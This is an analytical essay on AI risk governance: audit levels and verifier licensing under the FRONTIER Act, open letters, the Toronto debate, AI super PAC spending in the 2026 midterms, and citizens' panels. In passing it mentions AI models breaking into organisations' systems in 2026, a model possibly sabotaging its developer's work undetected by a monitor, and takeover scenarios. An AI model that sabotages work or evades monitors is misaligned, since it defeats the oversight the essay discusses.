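A first-level audit might confirm that a company ran the biological tests it described and got the results it published. A second-level audit might also confirm that staff followed the same procedures for models used only inside the company. Only the highest level could give much assurance that the company was not hiding a model or bad results. The proposal recommends the first level as a starting point for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

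The FRONTIER Act does not use these levels. Its verifiers would have continuing access to unredacted records, which should let them reach at least the second level if they had enough staff. But the developer would still control the computers that held the records, and the bill does not require methods that can withstand deliberate deception. Verifiers would have to describe any serious limits on their access, so readers could judge roughly how far to trust a favourable report.

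A label showing an audit's level would make audits easier to compare. Without one, two companies could both announce that they had passed an audit, even if one auditor had spent three weeks reading documents and the other a year testing the company's systems. But a higher level means only that the auditor checked the facts more thoroughly. Even with perfect access, an auditor could not certify that a model is free of misalignment.

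### Who would do the work, and for whom?

If five companies were in the top tier, verifiers would have to produce at least ten reports a year and keep working between reports. Other auditors would have to examine every large developer each year. METR has six people working at Anthropic alone. Verifiers could subcontract specialised work, but the subcontractors would have to meet the same rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest. Subcontracting would therefore help a verifier find a specialist, such as a biologist, without increasing the number of qualified specialists.

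Strict independence rules would make the shortage worse at first. It would probably be better to start with few verifiers and narrow assignments, such as checking whether monitoring covers all internal agents, and widen the work as more people learn to do it. Under the bill, verifiers would instead make a broad judgement about benefits and risks from the beginning.

Developers' freedom to choose their verifier is a more serious flaw. Fathom argues that competition will push verifiers to improve their methods, while the government removes those whose work fails. That would work if developers wanted the most accurate assessment, but a developer may prefer the most lenient or the cheapest, and a verifier known to be strict could lose business to a milder rival. The threat of losing a licence discourages leniency, but only weakly if failures are rare or take years to appear.

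Commerce could reduce this problem by using its power to order extra assessments when it wants to check a finding. If it regularly had a second verifier repeat parts of the first one's work, it could discover leniency without waiting for a disaster. Assigning verifiers by rotation would be simpler. Fiefia said that Utah's lawmakers were also considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors.

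Rotation would give more power to the Under Secretary, who already decides which verifiers get a licence. An administration close to the industry could license undemanding firms, and one hostile to a particular company could favour its harshest critics. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on licences but does not require the Under Secretary to follow their advice. Publishing the advice and the reasons for each decision would make favouritism easier to detect.

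Regulation can also protect large, established companies, which can afford auditors and may welcome rules that burden newcomers. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, said that large AI developers as well as safety advocates supported third-party audits. But the bill largely spares small firms, and its most expensive duty applies only to companies with billions in revenue. The start-up with $2 billion of revenue and $15 billion of spending would be exempt from that duty, while its larger rivals would have to pay for it.

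A more realistic concern is that licensing would protect established verifiers. The first firms to get licences would gain experience and contacts, and would help shape what Commerce regards as good practice. Later applicants would have to prove themselves against methods that those firms had helped establish, and a handful of verifiers could dominate, as the four largest accounting firms do in auditing. Commerce would then find it hard to revoke a poor verifier's licence, because too few others could take over its clients.

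## Open letters and staged debates

Congress will decide what to do about the FRONTIER Act under pressure from voters, few of whom will read an auditor's report. Most people hear about the dangers of AI through open letters, public debates, headlines and election advertisements, which are usually meant to win support as well as inform.

### The blog debate of 2008

A few months before the AAAI panel met at Asilomar, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. According to a review by Häggström (2013), Yudkowsky thought the explosion might take only weeks or even hours and produce an AI able to take over the world. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades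 and building on each other's work.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in writing, which let them answer each other in detail and left a record that anyone could check. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that AI had advanced faster and earlier in the 2010s than his arguments to Hanson had suggested. Events have not clearly vindicated either man. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in late 2026 as before, which is a real acceleration but far short of a takeover within weeks.

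The weakness of the format is its length. In 2013, Yudkowsky's institute collected the posts in a free book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, adding a transcript of the pair's 2011 in-person debate, a summary and a technical report. The book has 730 pages and would take about 24 hours to read at two minutes a page.

### Three public statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause, for at least six months, the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter did not ask them to stop all AI research or withdraw existing products. The institute counts 31,810 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

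No company paused, and a year later Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute, in *The Pause Letter*, that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Musk founded a new AI developer, xAI, within months of signing. Aguirre was more encouraged by governments, and pointed to President Biden's order on safety tests, the Bletchley Park summit and the European Union's AI Act. The letter probably helped to make AI risk a subject for politicians, but it didn't give rise to the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed two years before the letter.

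The Center for AI Safety, a Californian nonprofit, published a shorter statement that May. Its single sentence of 22 words calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to make it easier to voice such concerns and to show how many experts shared them. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders of Meta, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

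Because this sentence asked nobody to do anything in particular, people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it, and nobody could later accuse an executive who had signed of breaking a promise. The statement did help to make extinction a respectable topic. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, recalls with some surprise that people were discussing extinction in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament in the months before the Bletchley summit.

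On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists an unusual mixture of signatories, including five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. More than 50,000 people eventually signed.

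The signatories interpreted the statement differently. Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory described it in Asia Times as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The statement also leaves open who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, so a government that adopted it would still have to choose the judges.

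The institute released an American poll at the same time. It found that 64 percent wanted superintelligence to wait until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, while only 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but he was counting everyone who did not support the current situation, including anyone undecided, as an opponent of the race. The 64 percent figure is a fairer measure and is still a large majority.

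No country has adopted the ban, although the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would come close. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in September 2026, but AI models had broken into several organisations' systems that summer, and the statement may have had little to do with his call.

The signatures on an open letter show who is willing to be associated with its claim, which is useful to know when the signers are leading scientists. But they don't show how many people read the letter and declined to sign. Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers have a low response rate, but readers at least know how many people she asked and how the unworried respondents answered.

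### A vote in Toronto

The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at a sold-out concert hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Bengio and Tegmark, who is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued for the resolution. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

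The fullest account comes from von Wendt (2023), an open supporter of Bengio's side, in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Bengio said he had long thought superhuman AI was far off, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had convinced him it could arrive in 5 to 20 years. Tegmark put the risk of catastrophe above 10 percent and argued that nobody could simply assume such a system would be safe or impossible.

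LeCun agreed that superhuman AI was possible, but argued that engineers would make it docile and would not build systems they could not control. He also argued that well-meaning people would have better AI than criminals. He thought the risk was about as small as that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Mitchell expected AI to remain below human level for a long time. She called the threat ungrounded speculation and said that talking about it distracted from AI's real harms.

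The two sceptics, Mitchell and LeCun, disagreed about whether superhuman AI was coming, which may have helped them. Von Wendt suspects that Mitchell's flat dismissal of the idea made LeCun look like the moderate on stage. He also thinks that familiar points, such as the claim that people have always feared new technology, were easier to follow than arguments about how machines might pursue goals.

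Even attentive listeners can get a spoken argument wrong. Von Wendt first reported that Bengio had put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10 to 50 percent. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the range was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety.

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience agreed with the resolution and 33 percent disagreed, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. These were 64 percent for the resolution and 36 percent against. Under the rules, the side that gains support wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won although nearly two-thirds of the voters still disagreed with them.

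Munk Debates (2023) then reported that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. The votes do not show this, because three points is the net change. If 20 percent of the audience had switched from yes to no and 17 percent from no to yes, the totals would have moved by the same amount, but 37 percent would have changed their minds. It is also unclear whether opinion shifted at all, because the organisers did not say how many people replied to the email. Even a random sample of 1,000 would have a margin of error of about three points, and people who answer such an email are not a random sample.

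The votes show that most of this audience took the threat seriously both before and after hearing two eminent sceptics, but not how likely they thought it was. The resolution mentions no probability, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent could both vote yes. The audience had also chosen to come, whereas the organisers of a citizens' panel select members by lot. The debaters were trying to win, and nobody required them to say what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute did require this when it paired sceptics with worried experts.

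### Opponents write down what they agree on

Some well-known opponents tried a more cooperative format in 2025. That April, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. The same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. Larsen and Kapoor met in July at a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

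The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint text, and the two teams rewrote it until all were satisfied that it represented their views. It appeared that November as Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* and contains 11 points of agreement. Much of the text depends on defining "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Both teams think that AI will remain a fairly normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the world would not be normal at all if it arrived within a decade. They also agree that:

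- AI may soon match experts on most existing benchmarks and yet still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight, in 2029.
- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it from controlling critical systems.
- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should examine models during and after training, and whistleblowers need better protection.
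- Very rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

Large disagreements remain. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it any time soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can limit the damage if alignment fails, but the *AI 2027* team expects those controls to fail once AI becomes far more capable than people. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a separate rebuttal from the AI Futures Project, also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that society can give "speculative" risks a low priority.

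Opponents can agree and still be wrong. Both teams expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own in early 2029. That forecast already looks too cautious, because AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by September 2026.

The teams also promised to look for measurements that would show which future was coming. This will be hard, judging by an exchange on the newsletter Second Thoughts. The *AI 2027* team had reported that events were moving about 65 percent as fast as predicted. The newsletter's writer replied that the most important part of the forecast was how much AI would speed up AI research, and that by the team's own estimate, this speedup was only 17 percent of what they had predicted.

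Still, the joint text is more useful to a legislator than the vote in Toronto, because it identifies measures, such as independent audits, that make sense to people with very different expectations. But only a handful of researchers agreed on it, and they already accepted some regulation. If the industry's lobbyists had also had to agree, the text would probably have contained fewer measures.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

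Mitchell's complaint in Toronto was a common one in 2023. In an editorial that June, Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The Washington Post quoted critics who thought the warnings sounded more like religion than research. Critics argue that newspapers, officials and researchers have limited time, and that if they spend it on hypothetical future machines, they will neglect people whom AI already harms, for example through biased decisions or fake sexual images. Critics add that this focus suits technology companies, which would rather discuss a distant catastrophe than the faults of their current products.

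*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how much they would matter.

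The headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's ability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In every group of the last and largest experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

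One result in the second experiment pointed the other way. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the many hypotheses tested. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it, so chance is a reasonable explanation.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The study shows only that reading a few headlines about extinction does not make people dismiss present harms when a questionnaire covers both. Respondents could express worry about both dangers, but an editor with one front page or a minister with time for one bill has to choose, and the experiments did not examine such choices. They also could not measure any effects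 of years of coverage.

*Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, addresses the question of resources more directly and concludes that work on current harms has probably not lost any. The forum's readers have a stake in that answer. However, the burden of proof is on the critics, and they have not shown that talk about extinction took money or time from any particular programme on present harms.

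Campaigners have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public pressure. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they advise campaigners to talk about closer dangers, such as threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. That may be good advice for winning support, but a message's effectiveness is not evidence of how likely the danger is. People who hear only about these closer dangers may also not learn why many experts fear something worse.

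### People who warn and sell

When the heads of three leading developers signed the extinction statement, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether this was a marketing ploy. A company that calls its technology dangerous is also telling investors that the technology is powerful. It may also hope to influence rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to follow. Sceptics can have interests too. LeCun, for example, worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on AI and had reason to want few restrictions.

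Motives can't show which of them is right, especially since Hinton and Bengio, who had no AI company to promote, gave the same warning as the executives. What speakers give up to act on their warning is better evidence of their sincerity. Unlike the biologists of the 1970s, who stopped some of their own experiments, the executives who signed in 2023 went on training larger models.

Organisations that campaign for AI safety have interests as well. A few large donors, such as Musk and Open Philanthropy, have strongly influenced which worries get professional advocates. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute began a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States. The money does not make the institute's arguments wrong, but readers of its polls and petitions should know that it is also a campaign group.

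### The 2026 elections

Far larger sums went into the American midterm elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks specialised in AI. The table gives the figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided.

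| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Backers include | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; the investor Marc Andreessen | Anthropic; its chief executive Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future had the higher success rate, but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Races involving candidates with a record on AI were a better test of the networks' influence. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Bores lost, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. But Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had led the work on AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats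 in Congress with Public First's help.

Leading the Future and its allies had their most expensive general-election defeat in South Carolina, where they spent more than $4 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Public First's co-founder called the election results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). That is too strong, because Democrats did well across the country and Graham might have lost regardless of what AI groups spent. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But they did not yet rank it among the issues that decided their votes (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

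Voters could not easily see who was paying. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog's claim that this broke disclosure rules. The network also has a nonprofit arm that can run advertisements without naming its donors. HR NEWS adds that the safety side has transparency problems too.

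The networks' backers also gave directly. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. These donors may also have had reasons unrelated to AI. But voters have reason to want a judge whom neither side pays when people who earn their living from AI fund both sides of an argument about regulating it.

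### Advice from 2018

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research organisation, anticipated some of this in 2018. He warned that companies might deliberately spread doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies had done about cancer, and that academics might do so to protect their funding. His second paper on the subject, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018), proposes remedies.

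The tobacco comparison has proved only partly right, because the heads of three leading developers publicly affirmed the danger. Opponents of regulation found they could fund sympathetic candidates without disputing the science, and correcting false statements does little to counter such funding.

Baum also wanted experts to build a consensus and then publicise it, since people are more likely to accept a claim if they know experts agree on it. The extinction statement publicised a concern that many experts shared, but there was no consensus behind it, as the Toronto debate showed three weeks later. His advice to steer the media away from arguing over whether a danger is real and towards open questions about what to do looks better in hindsight. The joint text of 2025 is close to what he had in mind.

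Baum's proposal to damage the reputations of people who spread misinformation is riskier. His main example is the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had written that as far as he knew nobody was trying to build general AI, although a survey had found 45 projects. Critics could fairly hold that against Pinker. But Baum also counts as misinformation any claim that later proves false, and nobody can identify those claims in advance. In 2009 most AI researchers would probably have counted Yudkowsky's warnings as misinformation. Baum recognises that such attacks can backfire, and repeats a warning to climate scientists not to debate professional contrarians on television, because the contrarians are better at it. But LeCun and Mitchell were leading researchers, and leaving them out would have made the debate less informative.

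Finally, Baum urged people to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue, because partisan bills rarely pass in the United States. The Future of Life Institute followed this advice when it recruited both Bannon and Rice, and the FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties. The elections put this bipartisan support at risk, because the industry's biggest donors gave mainly to Republicans and many Democrats won by campaigning against technology companies. If the parties divide over AI, Congress will find it harder to pass even the audit and disclosure rules that Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team support.

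## Citizens' panels

A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people, usually a few dozen, chosen by lottery to study a public question, discuss it and make recommendations. Unlike people who sign open letters or pay for election advertisements, members have not joined a cause, and most have no connection with the AI industry. Since 2023, governments, universities and nonprofits have held several panels on AI. Few have dealt with catastrophic risk, although some of the strongest arguments for consulting the public come from people who study it.

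### Why ask the public?

Around 2000, physicists assessed whether a new particle collider in New York State might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth, and concluded that the risk was negligible. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent objected that the scientists whom a laboratory chose to consult were in effect deciding how much risk was acceptable. Their personal criteria might not match those of the public, or even of specialists in risk. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth amounts to an expected 8,000 deaths. Physicists can help estimate the probability, but they are not trained to judge whether an experiment is worth that many expected deaths.

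In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp made a similar objection to the academic study of human extinction, a field they both worked in. Most of its researchers were in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors paid for much of the work. By their count, Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million in grants on potential risks from AI by December 2021. The field's ideas were also reaching prime ministers and the UN. Cremer and Kemp thought it dangerous for such a small and unusual group to decide alone which risks count and what people may sacrifice to avoid them.

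Moral views can affect how risks are judged through the definitions people use. Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential risk includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". Under this definition, a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress is an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would be. People who accept the definition therefore have a strong reason to oppose a permanent halt to AI, which others may see as a sensible precaution.

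A similar problem arises over what to sacrifice to reduce these risks. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could come to exist even if humanity never leaves Earth. If each of them matters as much as a living person, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives, more than everyone alive today. A government that accepted this calculation could justify almost anything, including the constant surveillance of whole populations that Bostrom has discussed as a defence against some future technologies. Cremer and Kemp expect ordinary citizens to refuse such trade-offs. They want policies for reducing these risks to go through citizens' assemblies and then to a wider public for approval.

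Some supporters of citizens' panels admit that an unpopular moral view may still be correct. But they also argue that large, varied groups make better decisions, citing mathematical work in which a diverse group of problem-solvers beats a more able but more uniform one. This advantage depends on the members knowing something useful. If 61 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 94 percent of the time. If each has only a 40 percent chance, because the truth is counterintuitive, that figure falls to about 6 percent.

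### Expertise, speed and secrecy

Critics of this proposal can point out that the climate scientists who write for the IPCC are not typical citizens either, and few people would want to replace them with people chosen by lottery. Majorities have also held terrible moral views, for instance about slavery. But a citizens' panel doesn't have to replace experts. In Britain, ministers set the inflation target and specialists at the Bank of England choose the interest rate to meet it. The public could likewise help set a limit on AI risk and leave specialists to work out whether a model exceeds it.

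Speed is a more serious difficulty. Belgium's panel on AI took three months, but a government may have to decide within days whether to withdraw a model. A panel therefore can't manage an emergency, though it can decide beforehand what officials should treat as one. Its advice may go out of date as AI changes, but a permanent body with rotating members could revise it. The German-speaking part of Belgium already has a permanent citizens' council for other subjects.

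Companies also have good reasons not to show 60 strangers their trade secrets or the details of their safeguards against biological weapons. Panel members can say how often they would tolerate a safeguard failing without knowing how it works, but they have to trust whoever tells them how often it fails. At present that is either the developer or an evaluator the developer has given access.

### How a panel works

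Governments more often consult the public by inviting comments from anyone who wants to send them. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined how Australia, Colombia and the United States did this for AI risk. None made a special effort to hear from a varied group of people, and much of what people wrote was not reflected in policy. Choosing participants by lottery can help bring in a more varied group.

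Organisers usually send a large number of random invitations and then draw the members from the people who accept. For Belgium's panel, organisers sent 16,000 invitations to find 60 members, according to Agence Europe (2024). Because some kinds of people accept more readily than others, organisers balance the draw by age, sex, region, education and similar traits. For example, if 55 percent of the population has no degree, a panel of 60 needs 33 members without one to match the population. If only 300 of 1,000 volunteers lack a degree, each of them has an 11 percent chance of a place, while each of the 700 graduates has about a 4 percent chance of getting one of the other 27 places.

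Selecting members to match the population corrects only for traits the organisers measure. If technology enthusiasts accept invitations more often, the panel will still be more enthusiastic about technology than the public is, unless organisers also ask about attitudes. Even a random group of 60 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so an opinion poll better measures what the public thinks now. A panel is meant to show what people would think if they had time to learn about a subject and discuss it.

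The members first hear from and question experts, who ideally disagree with each other. They then discuss the subject in small groups with a facilitator. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes how organisers seat people with different backgrounds and opinions at each table. Finally, the members draft recommendations and vote on them. Often, only recommendations supported by more than 75 percent of the members go to policymakers. Under that rule, a proposal to ban superintelligence would need at least 46 votes in a panel of 60. Policymakers are rarely obliged to follow the recommendations, though some have to explain why they reject one.

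Organisers can bias the result at each stage. A panel asked to advise on how Europe can benefit from AI will probably not discuss whether companies should stop developing it. The choice of speakers matters just as much. Members are unlikely to make extinction a priority if they hear only from people who regard it as science fiction, and may think of little else if they hear only from Yudkowsky's allies. Facilitators can also soften a proposal when they merge it with others. The best protection is to have experts from opposing sides approve the question and the briefing material, let members call their own witnesses, and publish minority opinions. Giving the same question to two panels with different organisers would be a more convincing check, but an expensive one.

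### Belgium's sixty citizens

The Belgian government held its panel during its six-month presidency of the Council of the European Union. The members met in Brussels on three weekends between February and April 2024 and heard speakers from universities and business. Some members had never used AI. On the last day, after every member had commented on the draft, they approved an introduction to their report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), which the Belgian presidency published.

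Their nine "key messages" are mostly about everyday life. They wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and employers to use the time it saves for better work, not just to cut costs. They suggested a tax on robots to pay for retraining, and compensation for artists whose work AI systems imitate. They worried that a few companies, mostly outside Europe, decide how the technology develops, and thought this could endanger democracy. They also wanted people to stay involved in automated decisions, and the EU to lead efforts to reach global agreements. A poem by one member, Jonny, compares AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom, but none of the nine messages is mainly about catastrophe.

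The panel came too late to influence the EU's AI Act, because negotiators had already agreed on the text. The Belgian presidency's press release, *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, acknowledged "some distance" between the citizens' concerns and the law. The members complained that the Belgian media had shown little interest in them. They asked politicians to follow up on their work, but the presidency ended about two months later.

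Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, are much more critical. They observed this panel and an earlier one on virtual worlds, which the European Commission had organised with the same consultancy, Missions Publiques. Both panels introduced members to the technology through demonstrations like those at a trade show. In Belgium, some groups also tried an AI transcription tool, which failed. Petit and Oleart argue that the organisers framed both panels so that the results would support the EU's existing aims of more investment in digital technology and more partnership with business. They call this "citizenwashing", meaning officials use citizens to make a settled policy look democratic.

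Their evidence about framing is worrying, particularly since the Belgian report describes AI as a way to make European industry more competitive. But they accept that agreement with existing policy is not a fault in itself, and citizens may want investment for their own reasons. The members also made some demands that technology companies would be unlikely to support, such as a robot tax and an end to monopolies. The simpler criticism is that Belgium asked for advice after the main decision had been made, and without a firm commitment to respond.

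### Other exercises

During the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, the British nonprofit Connected by Data took 11 randomly chosen people to the AI Fringe, a series of public events in London. This People's Panel on AI made seven recommendations, including a global body to govern AI that would involve citizens as well as experts. Its members did not take part in the summit itself, and 11 people are too few to represent a country, even roughly.

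That year Anthropic worked with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project to have about 1,000 Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions online. The participants heard no experts and held no discussions, so the exercise was closer to an interactive poll than a panel. About half of the resulting rules overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on making the chatbot accessible to disabled people. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's rules and found that it was less biased than a model trained on the company's rules and about as capable. In 2024 the company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

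One principle is a small result, but it's easier to trace than anything that followed from the Belgian panel. Anthropic could act on the advice by itself and gave up little by doing so. The company had asked the public how a chatbot should behave, which is much less threatening to a developer than asking whether to build a more powerful one.

Switzerland held one of the better documented recent panels in November 2025. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, ran it with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents 20 proposals from 40 citizens and a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL's summary, *AI, good servant, bad master*, reports that people use AI heavily despite serious concerns about cyberattacks, fake videos and privacy. Combining a survey with an assembly is useful because readers can compare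 a larger sample's opinions with the conclusions of people who have studied the subject. But EPFL does AI research itself, and it can't turn the proposals into law.

In another recent exercise, about 150 people from all 27 EU countries gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, with AI as one topic among several. The Commission said the proposals would "inform its work", according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. That promise is so vague that outsiders could check whether it was kept only if the Commission published an answer to each recommendation.

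None of these exercises asked people to set a limit on catastrophic risk. The case for letting the public judge it therefore rests mostly on experience with other subjects.

### Do members change their minds?

Cremer and Kemp report that citizens who study a danger together often become more concerned about it and more willing to act. Assemblies on climate change, for example, have recommended sweeping policy changes. If the same happened with AI, panels would strengthen the case for regulation. But members of a climate assembly hear from scientists who largely agree, whereas AI experts disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely.

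Surveys before and after a panel can show how far members' opinions move. Belgium's organisers asked members about their attitudes to AI and to democracy at both points. Such results need careful reading, because in a group of 60 a net shift of ten percentage points is only six people. Members also follow the news during the months between the surveys, so organisers would have to survey a similar group of people who had not taken part to separate the effect of the panel from that of the news.

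The forecasters and AI experts who argued about extinction in 2022 and 2023 hardly changed their minds, but they began with firm opinions. Most panel members start without firm opinions, so they may learn more from the briefing, but a biased briefing may also mislead them more easily.

### Questions a panel could answer

A panel of sixty citizens can't find out whether a model will sabotage its developer's work or whether a monitor will detect the sabotage. If experts put the chance of a disaster between 0.1 and 30 percent, a vote by people who have just learned about the subject will not narrow that range.

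Citizens' panels can judge what to do about a given risk and who should bear it. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a licensed verifier would pass a model with expected benefits of $20 billion and expected damage of $10 billion. A panel might decide that harm to people who never chose to use the model should count three times as much as benefits to customers. If all the damage fell on such people, it would count as $30 billion, and the model would fail without any change in the experts' estimates. A panel could also say whether developers should have to prove that a model is safe or regulators should have to prove that it is dangerous, which sceptics and worried experts disagree about.

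The organisers would have to present the numbers carefully, because the format of a question can greatly change the public's estimates of extinction risk. People's idea of an acceptable risk may be just as unstable. A panel should see each risk in several forms, alongside familiar risks such as flying, and answer the same questions again on another day. If the answers still vary by a factor of a thousand, a government should not base a legal limit on them.

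Petit and Oleart cite the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who objects that panels expect everyone else to defer blindly to a few randomly chosen people. "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many," she writes. Voters can remove a minister but not a panel member, which supports the view of the British MPs who want an elected government to decide which AI risks are acceptable.

Ireland has a good answer to Lafont. Its assemblies only advise, and a parliamentary committee reviews their proposals. After citizens had considered same-sex marriage and abortion, the government put both questions to national referendums, so the whole electorate decided. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended an assembly on how the country should deal with AI's effects on education, health care and public services, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens'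 Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is a reasonable question for Ireland because it has little control over how fast American and Chinese companies develop frontier models.

### A global assembly

An Irish or Belgian panel also can't accept a risk of extinction on behalf of everyone else. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, therefore propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of both developers and national governments.

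They compare the race between the United States and China to a "stag hunt", a situation in which everyone does best by cooperating but will cooperate only if they trust the others to do the same. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each country, racing ahead is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from slowing down, so it should do so only if *p* is above 0.6. Anything that raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 would change its decision.

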